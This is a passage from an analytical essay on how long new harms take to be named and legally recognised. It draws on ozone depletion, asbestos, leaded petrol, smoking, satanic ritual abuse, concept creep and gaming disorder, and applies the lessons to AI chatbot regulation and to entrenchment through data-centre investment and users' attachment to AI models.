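ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from most ultraviolet radiation. The second releases the chlorine atom, which can then destroy another ozone molecule. Since CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for decades, the damage would continue long after people stopped emitting them.

Unlike Deane, who could point to sick workers, Molina and Rowland were relying on a calculation. No one had yet observed any ozone loss from CFCs, but they told the press that a 10 per cent loss could cause up to 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), written by people who worked on the later treaty, describes how industry reacted. CFC manufacturers bought full-page newspaper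 advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine reportedly suggested that the two chemists were KGB agents.

But some companies changed sides. SC Johnson began selling sprays without CFCs and advertised against those that contained them, and most American firms had switched by 1978, when the government banned CFCs in non-essential sprays. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans. The rest of Europe did not, although *Ozone and CFC's*, a chronology, records a voluntary agreement in 1979 to limit production. The American ban came four years after the warning and seven years before scientists raised the alarm about actual ozone losses over Antarctica, so legal recognition does not always have to wait until the damage is measured.

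Scientists also took a few years to publish the measurements. In 1981 Japanese, British and other Antarctic stations recorded ozone levels about 20 per cent lower than before, but none published the figures that year or checked with the others. Japanese scientists published a first report in 1984 but did not see what it implied. In March 1985 governments agreed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but mentioned CFCs only in an annex. Two months later Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone had been falling sharply every Antarctic spring. They blamed CFCs but did not yet have proof. People soon called the loss the "ozone hole". On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production.

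The discovery of the ozone hole plausibly triggered the Montreal Protocol, which came 28 months later, but it cannot explain the American ban or the Vienna Convention. The European Environment Agency has nevertheless written that the discovery triggered the international measures. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman himself attributed the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

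How long the response to ozone depletion took also depends on the end date chosen. A national ban came four years after the 1974 warning, and a treaty came after thirteen. Andersen and colleagues call the treaty's first controls "meagre", and governments tightened them repeatedly from 1990. By 2017 they had phased out 99 per cent of the substances the treaty covered. The ozone layer is recovering more slowly. A hole still formed over the Antarctic in 2025, though the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks it as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992.

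### Ten harms compared

The table gives dates for the same six milestones for each of ten harms. A question mark means that the date is uncertain or that another date would also be reasonable.

| Harm | First exposure | First warning | Name | First systematic measure | First legal recognition | First effective enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos disease (UK) | About 1880 | 1898 | 1927 | 1930 | 1931 | 1980s? |
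| Ozone depletion by CFCs | 1930s | 1974 | Early 1970s? | 1985 | 1978 (US) | 1978 (US sprays), 1989 (treaty) |
| Child abuse (US) | Centuries ago | 1860 (France) | 1962 | 1960s? | 1963? | Unclear |
| Sexual harassment (US) | Centuries ago | 1874? | 1975 | 1981 | 1976 | 1980s? |
| Genocide | Centuries ago | 1933? | 1944 | None agreed | 1948 | 1998 |
| Stalking (US) | Centuries ago? | 1980s? | About 1990 | 1998? | 1990 | 1990s? |
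| Dark patterns (US) | 2000s? | 2010? | 2010 | 2019 | 2020? | 2022? |
| Algorithmic discrimination (UK) | Late 1970s | 1986? | 2010s? | 1988? | 1988 | Unclear |
| Sexual deepfakes (US) | 2017 | 2017 | 2017 | 2019 | 2019 | Unclear |
| Harmful chatbot relationships (US) | 2010s? | 2023? | None settled | 2025? | 2025? | Unclear |

Of the seven harms that had a reasonably well-dated name by the time the law recognised them, six were recognised within about four years of being named. Dark patterns took about ten. The long delays came either before the harm was named, as with child abuse, or after the law recognised it, as with genocide.

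Several of the older harms took longest to be named, but this is only limited evidence that missing concepts were the main obstacle. Any official could have understood Deane's report on asbestos without the word "asbestosis", so during the 29 years before the word appeared, officials were largely refusing to respond. A name may also come late because people start to need one only when institutions are about to act. "First legal recognition" is a generous criterion, since a single trial judge's ruling meets it for sexual harassment.

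The lags for AI harms look short, but these harms are too recent for long lags to have been observed. Sexual deepfakes appeared in 2017, so as of December 2026 the longest observable lag for them is about nine years. Any deepfake harm that takes longer than that to gain legal recognition can't have a date in the table yet. It is fairer to ask which of the older harms gained legal recognition within nine years of the first warning. Of the first six in the table, only ozone depletion clearly did, though stalking may have too. The AI harms still compare well by this measure, but the table leaves out any that nobody has noticed yet.

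### The harms that never reached the law

The same problem affects any estimate that uses only finished cases. Suppose that historians know of ten harms. Five gained recognition in law after an average of 10 years, and the other five are still unrecognised after 30. A historian who studies only the successes will report a lag of 10 years. The average over all ten is at least

(5 × 10 + 5 × 30) ÷ 10 = 20 years.

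The average is "at least" 20 years because five of the ten harms are still unrecognised. If all five gain recognition after 50 years, the average will be 30. If one never does, the average will be meaningless, so it is better to report the share of harms recognised by a given age. For example, if each of the five recognised harms took exactly 10 years, the share was half at year 10 and still half at year 30. On this record, people who have just discovered a new harm have a one in two chance of seeing a law within a decade, so they would be wrong to expect one.

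Some of the five unrecognised harms might not be harms. If two of the warnings were mistaken, removing them lowers the minimum average to 17.5 years across the remaining eight. Including harms that nobody has noticed would raise the average, but no one can list them.

Historical collections are also biased. The European Environment Agency's collection is about early warnings and what came of them, and its lags are probably longer than typical ones because a hazard that a regulator dealt with in a few months makes a poor case study. Many of the people who write such histories also took part in the events, as Gee did as a union adviser and Andersen and colleagues did in work on the ozone treaty. They know things that outsiders don't, but they also have a stake in who turns out to have been right. The biases run in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

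### What separates fast cases from slow ones

An existing legal category makes recognition easier for those who want it, but does little if nobody in authority does. Some harms seem to gain recognition quickly because the law already has a category for them. Diane Williams could use Title VII, and the Race Relations Act already covered the St George's program. But the British inquiry of 1906 was set up to decide which industrial diseases deserved compensation, and it left out asbestos. Recognition can also be quick without an existing category, as when stalking laws spread across the United States within a few years although no existing crime fitted.

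Identifiable victims matter too, but it matters more that people can tell what injured them. Mesothelioma is normally very rare and asbestos is its main cause, so each case points to asbestos. Lung cancer has several causes, which makes the link harder to prove. Germany accepted that asbestos causes lung cancer while the disease was still uncommon, and Gee and Greenberg note that the later rise in smoking made the link much harder to prove. Ozone depletion had no identifiable victims, because no doctor could trace a particular skin cancer to a spray can. People relied instead on a forecast of 80,000 cases.

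Triggering events are the explanation that deserves the most suspicion, because it is easy to pick out a trigger once one knows what followed. The murder of Rebecca Schaeffer preceded the first stalking law, and the Jefferson documentary preceded stricter asbestos rules. But Nellie Kershaw's inquest in 1924 had a named victim, a known employer and medical evidence, and it still took four more years and several more reports to bring about even an inquiry. Testing the explanation properly would require counting the shocking events that led to nothing.

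Of the possible reasons some harms are recognised sooner than others, a short delay between cause and injury has the clearest mechanism, because there is no latency lacuna when people are hurt at once. This is a reason to expect the law to address deepfakes sooner than a harm that builds up over decades. But a short delay is not sufficient, since children's broken bones and women's lost jobs were immediate injuries that went unrecognised for generations. It is not necessary either, because governments restricted CFCs on the basis of a prediction.

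The last common explanation for quick recognition is weak organised opposition. It fits stalking and child abuse, where Pfohl found no organised group that stood to lose. Asbestos companies had much to lose, and cartels worked to keep substitutes off the market even though American oil refineries had been using mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s. CFC manufacturers also fought hard, but the law moved quickly, perhaps because their side split. Spray-can makers had cheaper alternatives, and by 1987 experts advising the EPA thought that substitutes for the other uses would cost only three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for less than two dollars a kilogram. How much opponents would lose by giving in seems to matter at least as much as how well organised they are.

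Ten cases are too few to show which of these five conditions mattered. Even if each condition is only recorded as present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, so most have no example in the table. The people who judged which conditions were present also already knew how each case had turned out. And the cases are not independent, since states copied one another's stalking laws, and some of the first deepfake laws extended older ones on intimate images.

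Comparing how different countries treated the same harm is more informative, because the harm stays constant. German and British doctors could read much the same reports on asbestos and lung cancer, but Germany began paying compensation in 1943, some forty years before Britain. The two countries differed in so many ways at the time that the reason can't be determined from this comparison. Spray cans offer a clearer one. The United States and European governments had the same evidence about the chemistry of CFCs, but the United States banned most CFC sprays while most of Europe went on using them. According to Andersen and colleagues, the European industry said that it had no alternatives, although the sprays it sold in the United States were already free of CFCs.

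## How harms become entrenched, and how fast

In the years between a warning and a law, people go on suffering the harm, as the asbestos workers did, and the practice that causes it may become harder to stop.

### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn named the delay *cultural lag* in 1922. He distinguished a society's *material culture*, such as its machines, buildings and raw materials, from its *adaptive culture*, the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to those things. Ogburn thought that in modern times the material culture usually changes first, and people live under rules made for earlier conditions until the adaptive culture changes too.

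Ogburn's main example was accidents at work. Under American common law, an injured worker had to sue and show that the employer was negligent. Ogburn thought this was tolerable while tools were simple and accidents few. Factories and railways then made accidents common, while judges gave employers new defences. From 1841, for instance, an employer could escape liability if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Ogburn estimated that about 3,500 of the 3.5 million men in industrial jobs died in accidents in 1870, based on the death rate of 1913. Workers' compensation, which pays without a lawsuit over fault, became general only around 1915. Ogburn thought the country had needed it since some time between 1850 and 1870, which makes the lag about half a century.

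Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, so the idea was available for much of that time. Ogburn thought the delay arose partly because one class needed the change but legislators representing everybody had to make it. He also admitted that the start of a lag is hard to date and that not every proposed reform is an improvement.

A practice can last a long time without becoming entrenched. Five American states had workers' compensation laws in force at the beginning of 1912, and 42 of the 48 had them ten years later. Many workers suffered badly during the half-century of delay, but the delay did not make reform especially hard once it began.

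In *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) call the same delay the "pacing problem" and argue that regulation often emerges only after significant harm. One of their examples is the EU's AI Act, which they say was spurred by the release of generative AI models. ChatGPT's release did lead to changes in the act, but the European Commission had already proposed it nineteen months earlier, in April 2021.

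### The Collingridge dilemma

Cultural lag explains why a response comes late, and David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why a late response is difficult. While a technology is young, people could easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow", in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge used the car as his example. As Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) recounts it, the design of cars was easy to change in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, and by the time everybody could see it, change was difficult.

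Collingridge attributes entrenchment to interdependence. Other technologies adjust to the first one, so changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts more weight on the political support a technology gains once it is widely used, from owners, workers and customers who want it to continue.

Forecasts can make this worse through what Collingridge called the *hedging circle*. Energy planners expect demand to grow, so they build generous capacity to be safe. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more, so the forecast seems to have been right. The planners never find out whether people would have managed with less.

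Collingridge's remedy was to prefer *corrigible* decisions, whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Croy objects that flexibility costs money. Deciding how much of it is worth paying for requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, and Collingridge denied that anyone could predict this early on. Croy's more modest proposal is to ensure that some of the options under development are corrigible.

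The dilemma also tends to overstate early ignorance. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new machine often does damage in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant, so regulators can understand the risk. It argues that risks are harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to an innovation, or when the technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined. Chatbots seem to fit both descriptions.

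### Lock-in through increasing returns

A technology can also become hard to replace without anybody defending it. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained this through *increasing returns*, meaning that some technologies become more valuable to the next adopter as more people adopt them, because makers learn from experience or because users benefit from one another. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars have just arrived. Drivers don't care which side of the road they use, as long as others use the same one. By chance, more drivers use one side at first, and everybody else then joins them. After that, a small payment would not persuade individual drivers to switch, although a government can move everybody at once, as Sweden's did in September 1967.

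Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that an economy can become locked in to a technology that is not the most efficient, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies will not easily dislodge it. Puffert, in *Path dependence*, reproduces the payoffs from one version of the model, some of which are:

| Number who have already adopted it | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
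|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of technology A to the next adopter | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of technology B to the next adopter | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, so chooses A. This makes A slightly more valuable and leaves B at 4, so the next person chooses A too. After ninety people have chosen A, a newcomer gets 19 from it. If all ninety had chosen B, the newcomer would have got 31 from B.

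With the same numbers, changing course costs more the later it begins. Suppose a government pays each newcomer just enough to make B as attractive as A. If it starts at once, it pays the first person 6, the second 5.7, and so on, and after 20 people B needs no more subsidy. The total is 63. If the government waits until 90 people have chosen A, it must pay the first newcomer 15 and continue the payments for 50 people. The total is then 382.5, about six times as much, and the original 90 still have A.

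The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can often see such a trap coming. A company that owned B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert replies that people seldom have that much foresight about a new product. Harms add a further difficulty, because the table shows the adopters' payoffs and the person harmed may be somebody else. A company usually can't charge bystanders for not hurting them the way it can charge customers for a better product.

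### How far use can spread before a concept arrives

The spread of a new product often follows an S-shaped curve. It is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as fewer people remain to take it up. A common formula for the curve is

s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

Here s(t) is use at time t as a share of its eventual ceiling, m is the time at which use reaches half the ceiling, and r sets how fast use grows. If use takes T years to grow from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling, then r = (ln 81)/T, because the ratio of s to 1 − s rises from 1/9 to 9 in that time, a factor of 81. If t = 0 when use is at 10 per cent of the ceiling, then m = T/2.

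Suppose work on a harm concept starts at the same moment. The table shows how far use has spread by the time the concept arrives. Eleven years is the time between the coining of the term "sexual harassment" and the first Supreme Court ruling on it. Three years would be fast by historical standards.

| Years for use to grow from 10% to 90% | Concept takes 1 year | Concept takes 3 years | Concept takes 11 years |
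|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13% | 20% | 70% |
| 8 | 16% | 37% | 98% |
| 4 | 25% | 75% | Over 99% |

If a technology takes eight years to spread, shortening the lag before a concept forms from eleven years to three makes a large difference. But if the technology spreads in four years, a concept that takes three years to form still arrives when use is at three quarters of its ceiling. To arrive before use reaches the halfway point, a concept has to form in less than half the time the technology takes to spread.

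The middle row is a reasonable guess for occasional AI use at work. The polling company Gallup found that 21 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in 2023. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), it put the share at 53 per cent for the third quarter of 2026. These two points imply a T of about ten years if every employee will eventually use AI, or about seven if use will level off at 70 per cent, but they are not enough to determine where use will level off. A particular product, such as a companion chatbot, may spread much faster than AI as a whole.

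The model leaves out a good deal:

- A concept is only a start. Laws and enforcement may take many more years.
- Work on the concept may begin before use reaches 10 per cent, as the warning about ozone came before anyone had observed the damage, or long afterwards.
- Fast spread may itself shorten the lag, because it produces more victims who can compare their experiences.
- Use can fall, and a well-publicised warning may make it fall.
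- Wide use is not the same as entrenchment. Millions of people may use something that they could give up tomorrow.

The last omission is the most serious. How hard a practice is to give up depends on what has come to rely on it, which may be people's habits and attachments, investments, organisational routines, or the law.

### Personal dependence

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but the company removed it in February.

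Attachment to GPT-4o therefore delayed the change by about six months. The protests don't show how common such attachment is, since contented or indifferent users had no reason to protest. But 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people, and some of them felt harmed by the withdrawal. The warmth they missed was also part of what worried the model's critics. This kind of entrenchment is awkward for regulators, because the people they want to protect may object.

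### Sunk investment

Companies that have paid for a factory will usually keep operating it as long as it covers its running costs, even if they would not build it again. Genus and Stirling write that Collingridge associated inflexible technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Large AI data centres have all four features.

In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports this figure and third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. A company in this position needs usage to keep growing and has a strong reason to oppose rules that would slow that growth.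 Something like the hedging circle is also possible, since companies with unused computing capacity will look for ways to use it.

But this investment entrenches AI in general much more than any one harmful use. The same chips can run a companion chatbot for lonely teenagers or a program that checks invoices. Restricting the chatbot would threaten the business built on it, but would not make the data centre worthless.

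### Institutional reliance

An organisation comes to rely on a technology when it drops its old way of working. Once a hospital has let go of the people who used to do a task, it can't return to the old method just by switching off the software.

So far, AI use at work seems widespread but shallow. In Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2026, only 16 per cent of employees used AI daily, less than a third of those who used it at all. According to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of American businesses use AI, though in computing and publishing the share is above 60 per cent. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 per cent of companies saw any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Many of the companies that see no effect could probably give up a particular AI tool without much loss.

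These averages may hide deep reliance in a few places. Software companies are a likely example, since AI may have written their newer code, which may be hard to maintain without AI. Reliance can also grow where nobody planned it. Currie and colleagues note that a chatbot built for customer service poses little risk until somebody uses it for mental health advice.

### Protective law

The law can entrench a practice by shielding those who profit from it, as the judges of the 1840s shielded employers. One way to shield them is to stop other authorities from making rules. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. The next month, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation of AI. In December President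 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department later joined xAI's suit against Colorado.

The states have mostly kept legislating. *The Chatbot Moment* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in 2026, and *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted eleven states that had passed one by June. An Illinois bill on AI developers won nearly unanimous support despite Trump's threat (Fortune, 2026). Companies reasonably complain about having to follow many different state laws, and a single federal law could in principle be stricter than most of them. But banning state laws without replacing them would protect current practice.

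Companies can also influence what the rules say. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but with changes that favoured companies. Five exempted chatbots inside another service, which could exclude Google and Meta products. The bills also limited who could sue, in some cases leaving enforcement entirely to the state attorney general, and narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a child.

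Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The bills' similar wording suggested coordination, but Transformer could not establish who wrote it. In September, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) described Google as an author of such laws and reported that technology companies wanted safety rules that would exempt some of their main products.

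There is a reasonable argument for some of the changes. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, argues that a stricter duty to identify children would force companies to collect more data about everybody. The exemption for chatbots inside other services is harder to justify, because they can harm a child in the same ways as standalone chatbots.

Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who campaigned for a different bill in Hawaii, feared legislators would be "cementing the status quo" while believing they had fixed the problem. If he was right, a harm could become more entrenched even as the law recognized it. By June, four of the six states had passed some chatbot law, though not necessarily the bill Transformer had examined.

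### Leaded petrol and smoking

Entrenched practices sometimes end, as the use of leaded petrol in cars did. General Motors engineers discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. In 1924, five workers died at a New Jersey refinery that made the compound, and the next year public health experts warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison whole cities. A federal committee found no good grounds for a ban and left further research largely to the industry. Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, held that exposure below a certain threshold was safe. Genus and Stirling cite this mistaken threshold as an example of how a few experts can dominate a field.

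Lead is therefore a poor example of the ignorance in Collingridge's dilemma. Although nobody could have predicted leaded petrol in 1908, warnings began within two years of its going on sale. The concept of lead poisoning was already centuries old, but there was no agreement that small amounts could harm people who showed no obvious symptoms.

By the 1970s nearly every American car, refinery and filling station was set up for leaded petrol, but regulators still got rid of it. New cars needed catalytic converters to meet limits on other pollutants, and because lead ruined the converters, filling stations had to sell unleaded petrol from the mid-1970s. The interdependence of cars and fuel that had helped to entrench lead now helped to remove it. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90 per cent by the start of 1986. It expected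 this to cost about $600 million in the first year, with benefits several times as large. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, mainly because of the change in petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 73 years after the first sale, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

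Smoking has declined more slowly. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men, and the next year about 42 per cent of American adults smoked. That share took about forty years to halve, and by 2022 it was below 12 per cent. Laws protecting the industry played a part here too. The 1965 act that put health warnings on cigarette packets also stopped states from requiring different ones. In 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. A later Surgeon General's report estimated that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans in the half century after 1964.

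Both industries were rich and well organised, so the difference in speed probably depended more on what had to change. Refiners could remove the lead and still sell petrol, and most drivers hardly noticed. Nobody could remove the harm from cigarettes while keeping what smokers wanted, so millions of addicted people had to quit one by one. If so, a harmful chatbot feature should be easier to remove when users would barely miss it than when it is the reason they come back.

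Two successes are too few to show how often people reverse entrenched harms, but they show that entrenchment is a matter of degree. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reaches a similar conclusion from the record of environmental regulation, in which advocates of control often lose once or twice before they win. It counts this as success only if the damage done in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. Some of the lead that cars emitted before the ban is still in the soil beside busy roads.

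## What goes wrong when a harm is named too early or badly

If harmful practices get harder to stop the longer they continue, people have good reason to name a suspected harm early. But a name can also do damage if it describes something that isn't happening, gets applied to cases it doesn't fit, leads people to blame the wrong party, or becomes so familiar that nobody reacts to it.

### Satanic ritual abuse

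In August 1983 a mother in Manhattan Beach, California, told the police that a teacher at the McMartin preschool had molested her son. The police wrote to about 200 families, asking them to question their children. A therapy centre then interviewed some 400 children and concluded that more than 350 were victims. The children's stories came to include animal sacrifice and secret tunnels under the school. Prosecutors charged seven people, dropped the charges against five, and failed to convict the other two in trials that ended in 1990. The case cost about $15 million, and one defendant, Raymond Buckey, spent almost five years in jail.

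By then people across the United States and Britain were looking for "satanic ritual abuse", the organised abuse of children by devil-worshipping cults. There were checklists of symptoms and training courses for police and social workers, and in 1990 Idaho passed a law against the "ritualized abuse" of children. But the concept came with no test that could have shown the abuse to be absent. Many interviewers took a child's denial as a sign of fear, so they counted both denials and disclosures as evidence of abuse.

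In 1998 the psychologist Sena Garven and colleagues tried the McMartin interviewers' techniques on children aged three to six, asking about a man who had visited their class to tell a story. The children wrongly agreed with 58 per cent of the misleading questions when interviewers praised the answers they wanted and said that other children had already given those answers, compared with 17 per cent when interviewers used leading questions alone. Official inquiries failed to find the cults. The anthropologist Jean La Fontaine examined 84 British cases for the government and reported in 1994 that three involved rituals, which the abusers had used as a cover for sexual abuse, and none involved satanism. Fran and Dan Keller, who ran a day-care centre in Texas, spent 21 years in prison before the state released them in 2013.

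Sociologists call such an episode a *moral panic*, a term that Stanley Cohen popularised in 1972 for public alarm out of proportion to the danger. The term is easier to apply afterwards, because one has to know how great the danger was to judge whether the alarm was excessive. A sceptic in 1975 could have applied it to concern about sexual harassment. The political scientist Ross Cheit has argued that some of the prosecutions of the 1980s rested on good evidence of ordinary sexual abuse, and that describing them as a panic made people too ready to disbelieve children. If so, the false concept harmed abused children as well as innocent defendants.

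The episode is a problem for the view that more receptive listening is the main remedy for missing concepts. The interviewers believed they were listening to powerless people whose experiences others refused to hear. But they skipped the other half of Goetze's advice, which is to check that an unfamiliar concept is well formed before helping to spread it.

### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

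Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), studied how often such mistakes happen in environmental and health regulation. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and compiled 88 alleged false alarms. They accepted a case as a real false alarm only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk was not there. For that evidence they relied first on international expert panels, then on national ones, then on journal articles.

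| Hansen and Tickner's category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
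| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms make up 4.5 per cent of the list, but other denominators are just as reasonable. Leaving out the undecided and unregulated cases gives 4 in 45, or 9 per cent. Counting only cases where the evidence showed either a real risk or a false alarm gives 4 in 32, or 12.5 per cent. None of these figures measures how often regulators get things wrong, because the cases came mostly from a few books and articles by critics of regulation and are not a sample of all regulations.

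Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. For instance, they count monosodium glutamate as a real risk, which many food scientists would dispute. Some of the 32 undecided cases will presumably turn out to be harmless too. They also exclude alarms that led to no regulation, which is a more serious limit for anyone interested in harm concepts, because a false concept can do damage without regulation. No government banned the MMR vaccine, but vaccination rates fell in Britain because parents feared it caused autism.

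Three of the four false alarms did mainly economic harm. The exception began in 1976, when a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain of swine flu. The outbreak fitted three popular theories about when the next great epidemic was due, and the government set out to vaccinate the entire American population. It stopped after vaccinating about 40 million people because of reports of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. By mid-December, 107 cases of the disease had been reported, six of them fatal. The flu epidemic never came. One expert adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee's minutes show no real discussion of the idea.

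Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced and is no reason to avoid precaution where it is warranted. Their evidence shows that critics of regulation dismiss risks as false alarms far too easily, since more than a quarter of the critics' own examples were real risks. It gives much less support to the idea that false alarms are rare, and it doesn't cover criminal accusations.

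### Concept creep

A sound concept can also broaden over time. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychology's concepts of harm had been expanding *horizontally*, to new kinds of case, and *vertically*, to milder ones. One of his examples is bullying, a word psychologists used in the 1970s for intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The concept later spread horizontally to behavior in offices and online, and to leaving people out. It also spread vertically to single incidents, unintended slights, and acts against people with equal or greater power.

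Haslam thought that broadening the concept of a harm could do good as well as damage. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) points out that calling severe neglect "abuse" lets people recognise it as a problem. Women miners and construction workers did something similar for hostility from co-workers when they widened "sexual harassment" to include it. The fear is that people will become oversensitive to minor harms, take severe ones less seriously, or divide the world into victims and villains. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two popular readings of the trend, that society is extending its moral concern and that it is producing fragile people. The first could be true of some concepts and the second of others.

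Researchers have tested the theory on large collections of text. One test of vertical creep takes each use of a word such as "trauma", looks at the five words on either side, and scores them for how negative and emotionally intense people find them. If a word is spreading to milder cases, its neighbours should become milder. The results conflict:

- In 871,340 psychology abstracts, the severity score of "trauma" fell from the 1970s onwards, as the theory predicts.
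- *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* expected the same for its two words and found that both became more severe.
- Pisl, Bucur and Podina (2025), in *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, used the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles from 1970 to 2023. "Depression" became more severe, while "anxiety" and "trauma" showed no significant change.

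Pisl and colleagues also found a likely reason for the rise. Newspapers increasingly used "depression" in articles about mental health, where the surrounding words are grimmer than in articles about the economy. Once they allowed for this, the year of publication made no significant difference. The method measures the words around a term rather than the cases people apply it to, which is an obvious weakness because a journalist can describe a mild case in alarming language.

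A more direct test compares official criteria. Haslam and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people using successive editions of the American psychiatric manual. It found no general loosening between 1980 and 2013, although the criteria for some conditions, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, did loosen. So vertical creep seems to have occurred in some concepts but not others. The evidence that creep harms anyone is even weaker. People with broader concepts of mental illness are more willing to seek professional help, which may lead to needed care or unnecessary treatment.

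### From "internet addiction" to gaming disorder

The dispute over gaming disorder is partly about whether the term "addiction" is applied too broadly. In 1995 the American psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg posted criteria for "internet addiction disorder" online as a joke about diagnostic manuals. In 1996 the psychologist Kimberly Young, who took the problem seriously, adapted the criteria for pathological gambling to people who could not control their internet use.

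"Internet addiction" was a poor concept. It combined gambling, pornography, chatting and games, which might have little in common except being online, and it had no agreed criteria. Chinese parents still sent teenagers to camps and clinics to be treated for it. In some places the treatment included electric shocks, until the health ministry ordered a halt to them in 2009.

Psychiatrists then narrowed the concept. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association listed "internet gaming disorder" as a condition for further study, without making it an official diagnosis. The World Health Organization went further and included "gaming disorder" in the new edition of its International Classification of Diseases, which member states adopted in 2019 and which took effect in 2022. Under its criteria, a person with the disorder has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and activities,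 and carries on despite the damage. The pattern must also seriously impair the person's life, normally for at least a year, so long hours of play alone do not qualify.

Supporters such as the psychologist Hans-Jürgen Rumpf argued that patients were already asking for help, and that a diagnosis would let clinics treat them, insurers pay for their treatment, and health services count them. In 2017 a group of researchers led by the games scholar Espen Aarseth objected that the existing studies were poor and relied too much on research on drugs and gambling. They also argued that heavy gaming might be a way of coping with depression or another problem, and feared that the diagnosis would stigmatise millions of healthy players. Trade associations for games companies also opposed it.

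The disorder seems to be rare. Andrew Przybylski and colleagues estimated in 2017 that between 0.3 and 1 per cent of the general population might meet the American criteria, so even a fairly accurate questionnaire would wrongly flag many healthy players. This is an argument against screening every teenager, but not against diagnosing people who come to a clinic with severe problems. On balance, the WHO's concept looks defensible, and far better than the one it grew out of, because it requires serious impairment. It is still unclear whether it describes a separate disorder. Critics are right to worry about what governments do with such ideas. In 2021 China limited all minors to about three hours of online games a week, including the great majority who had no disorder.

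### Jaywalking

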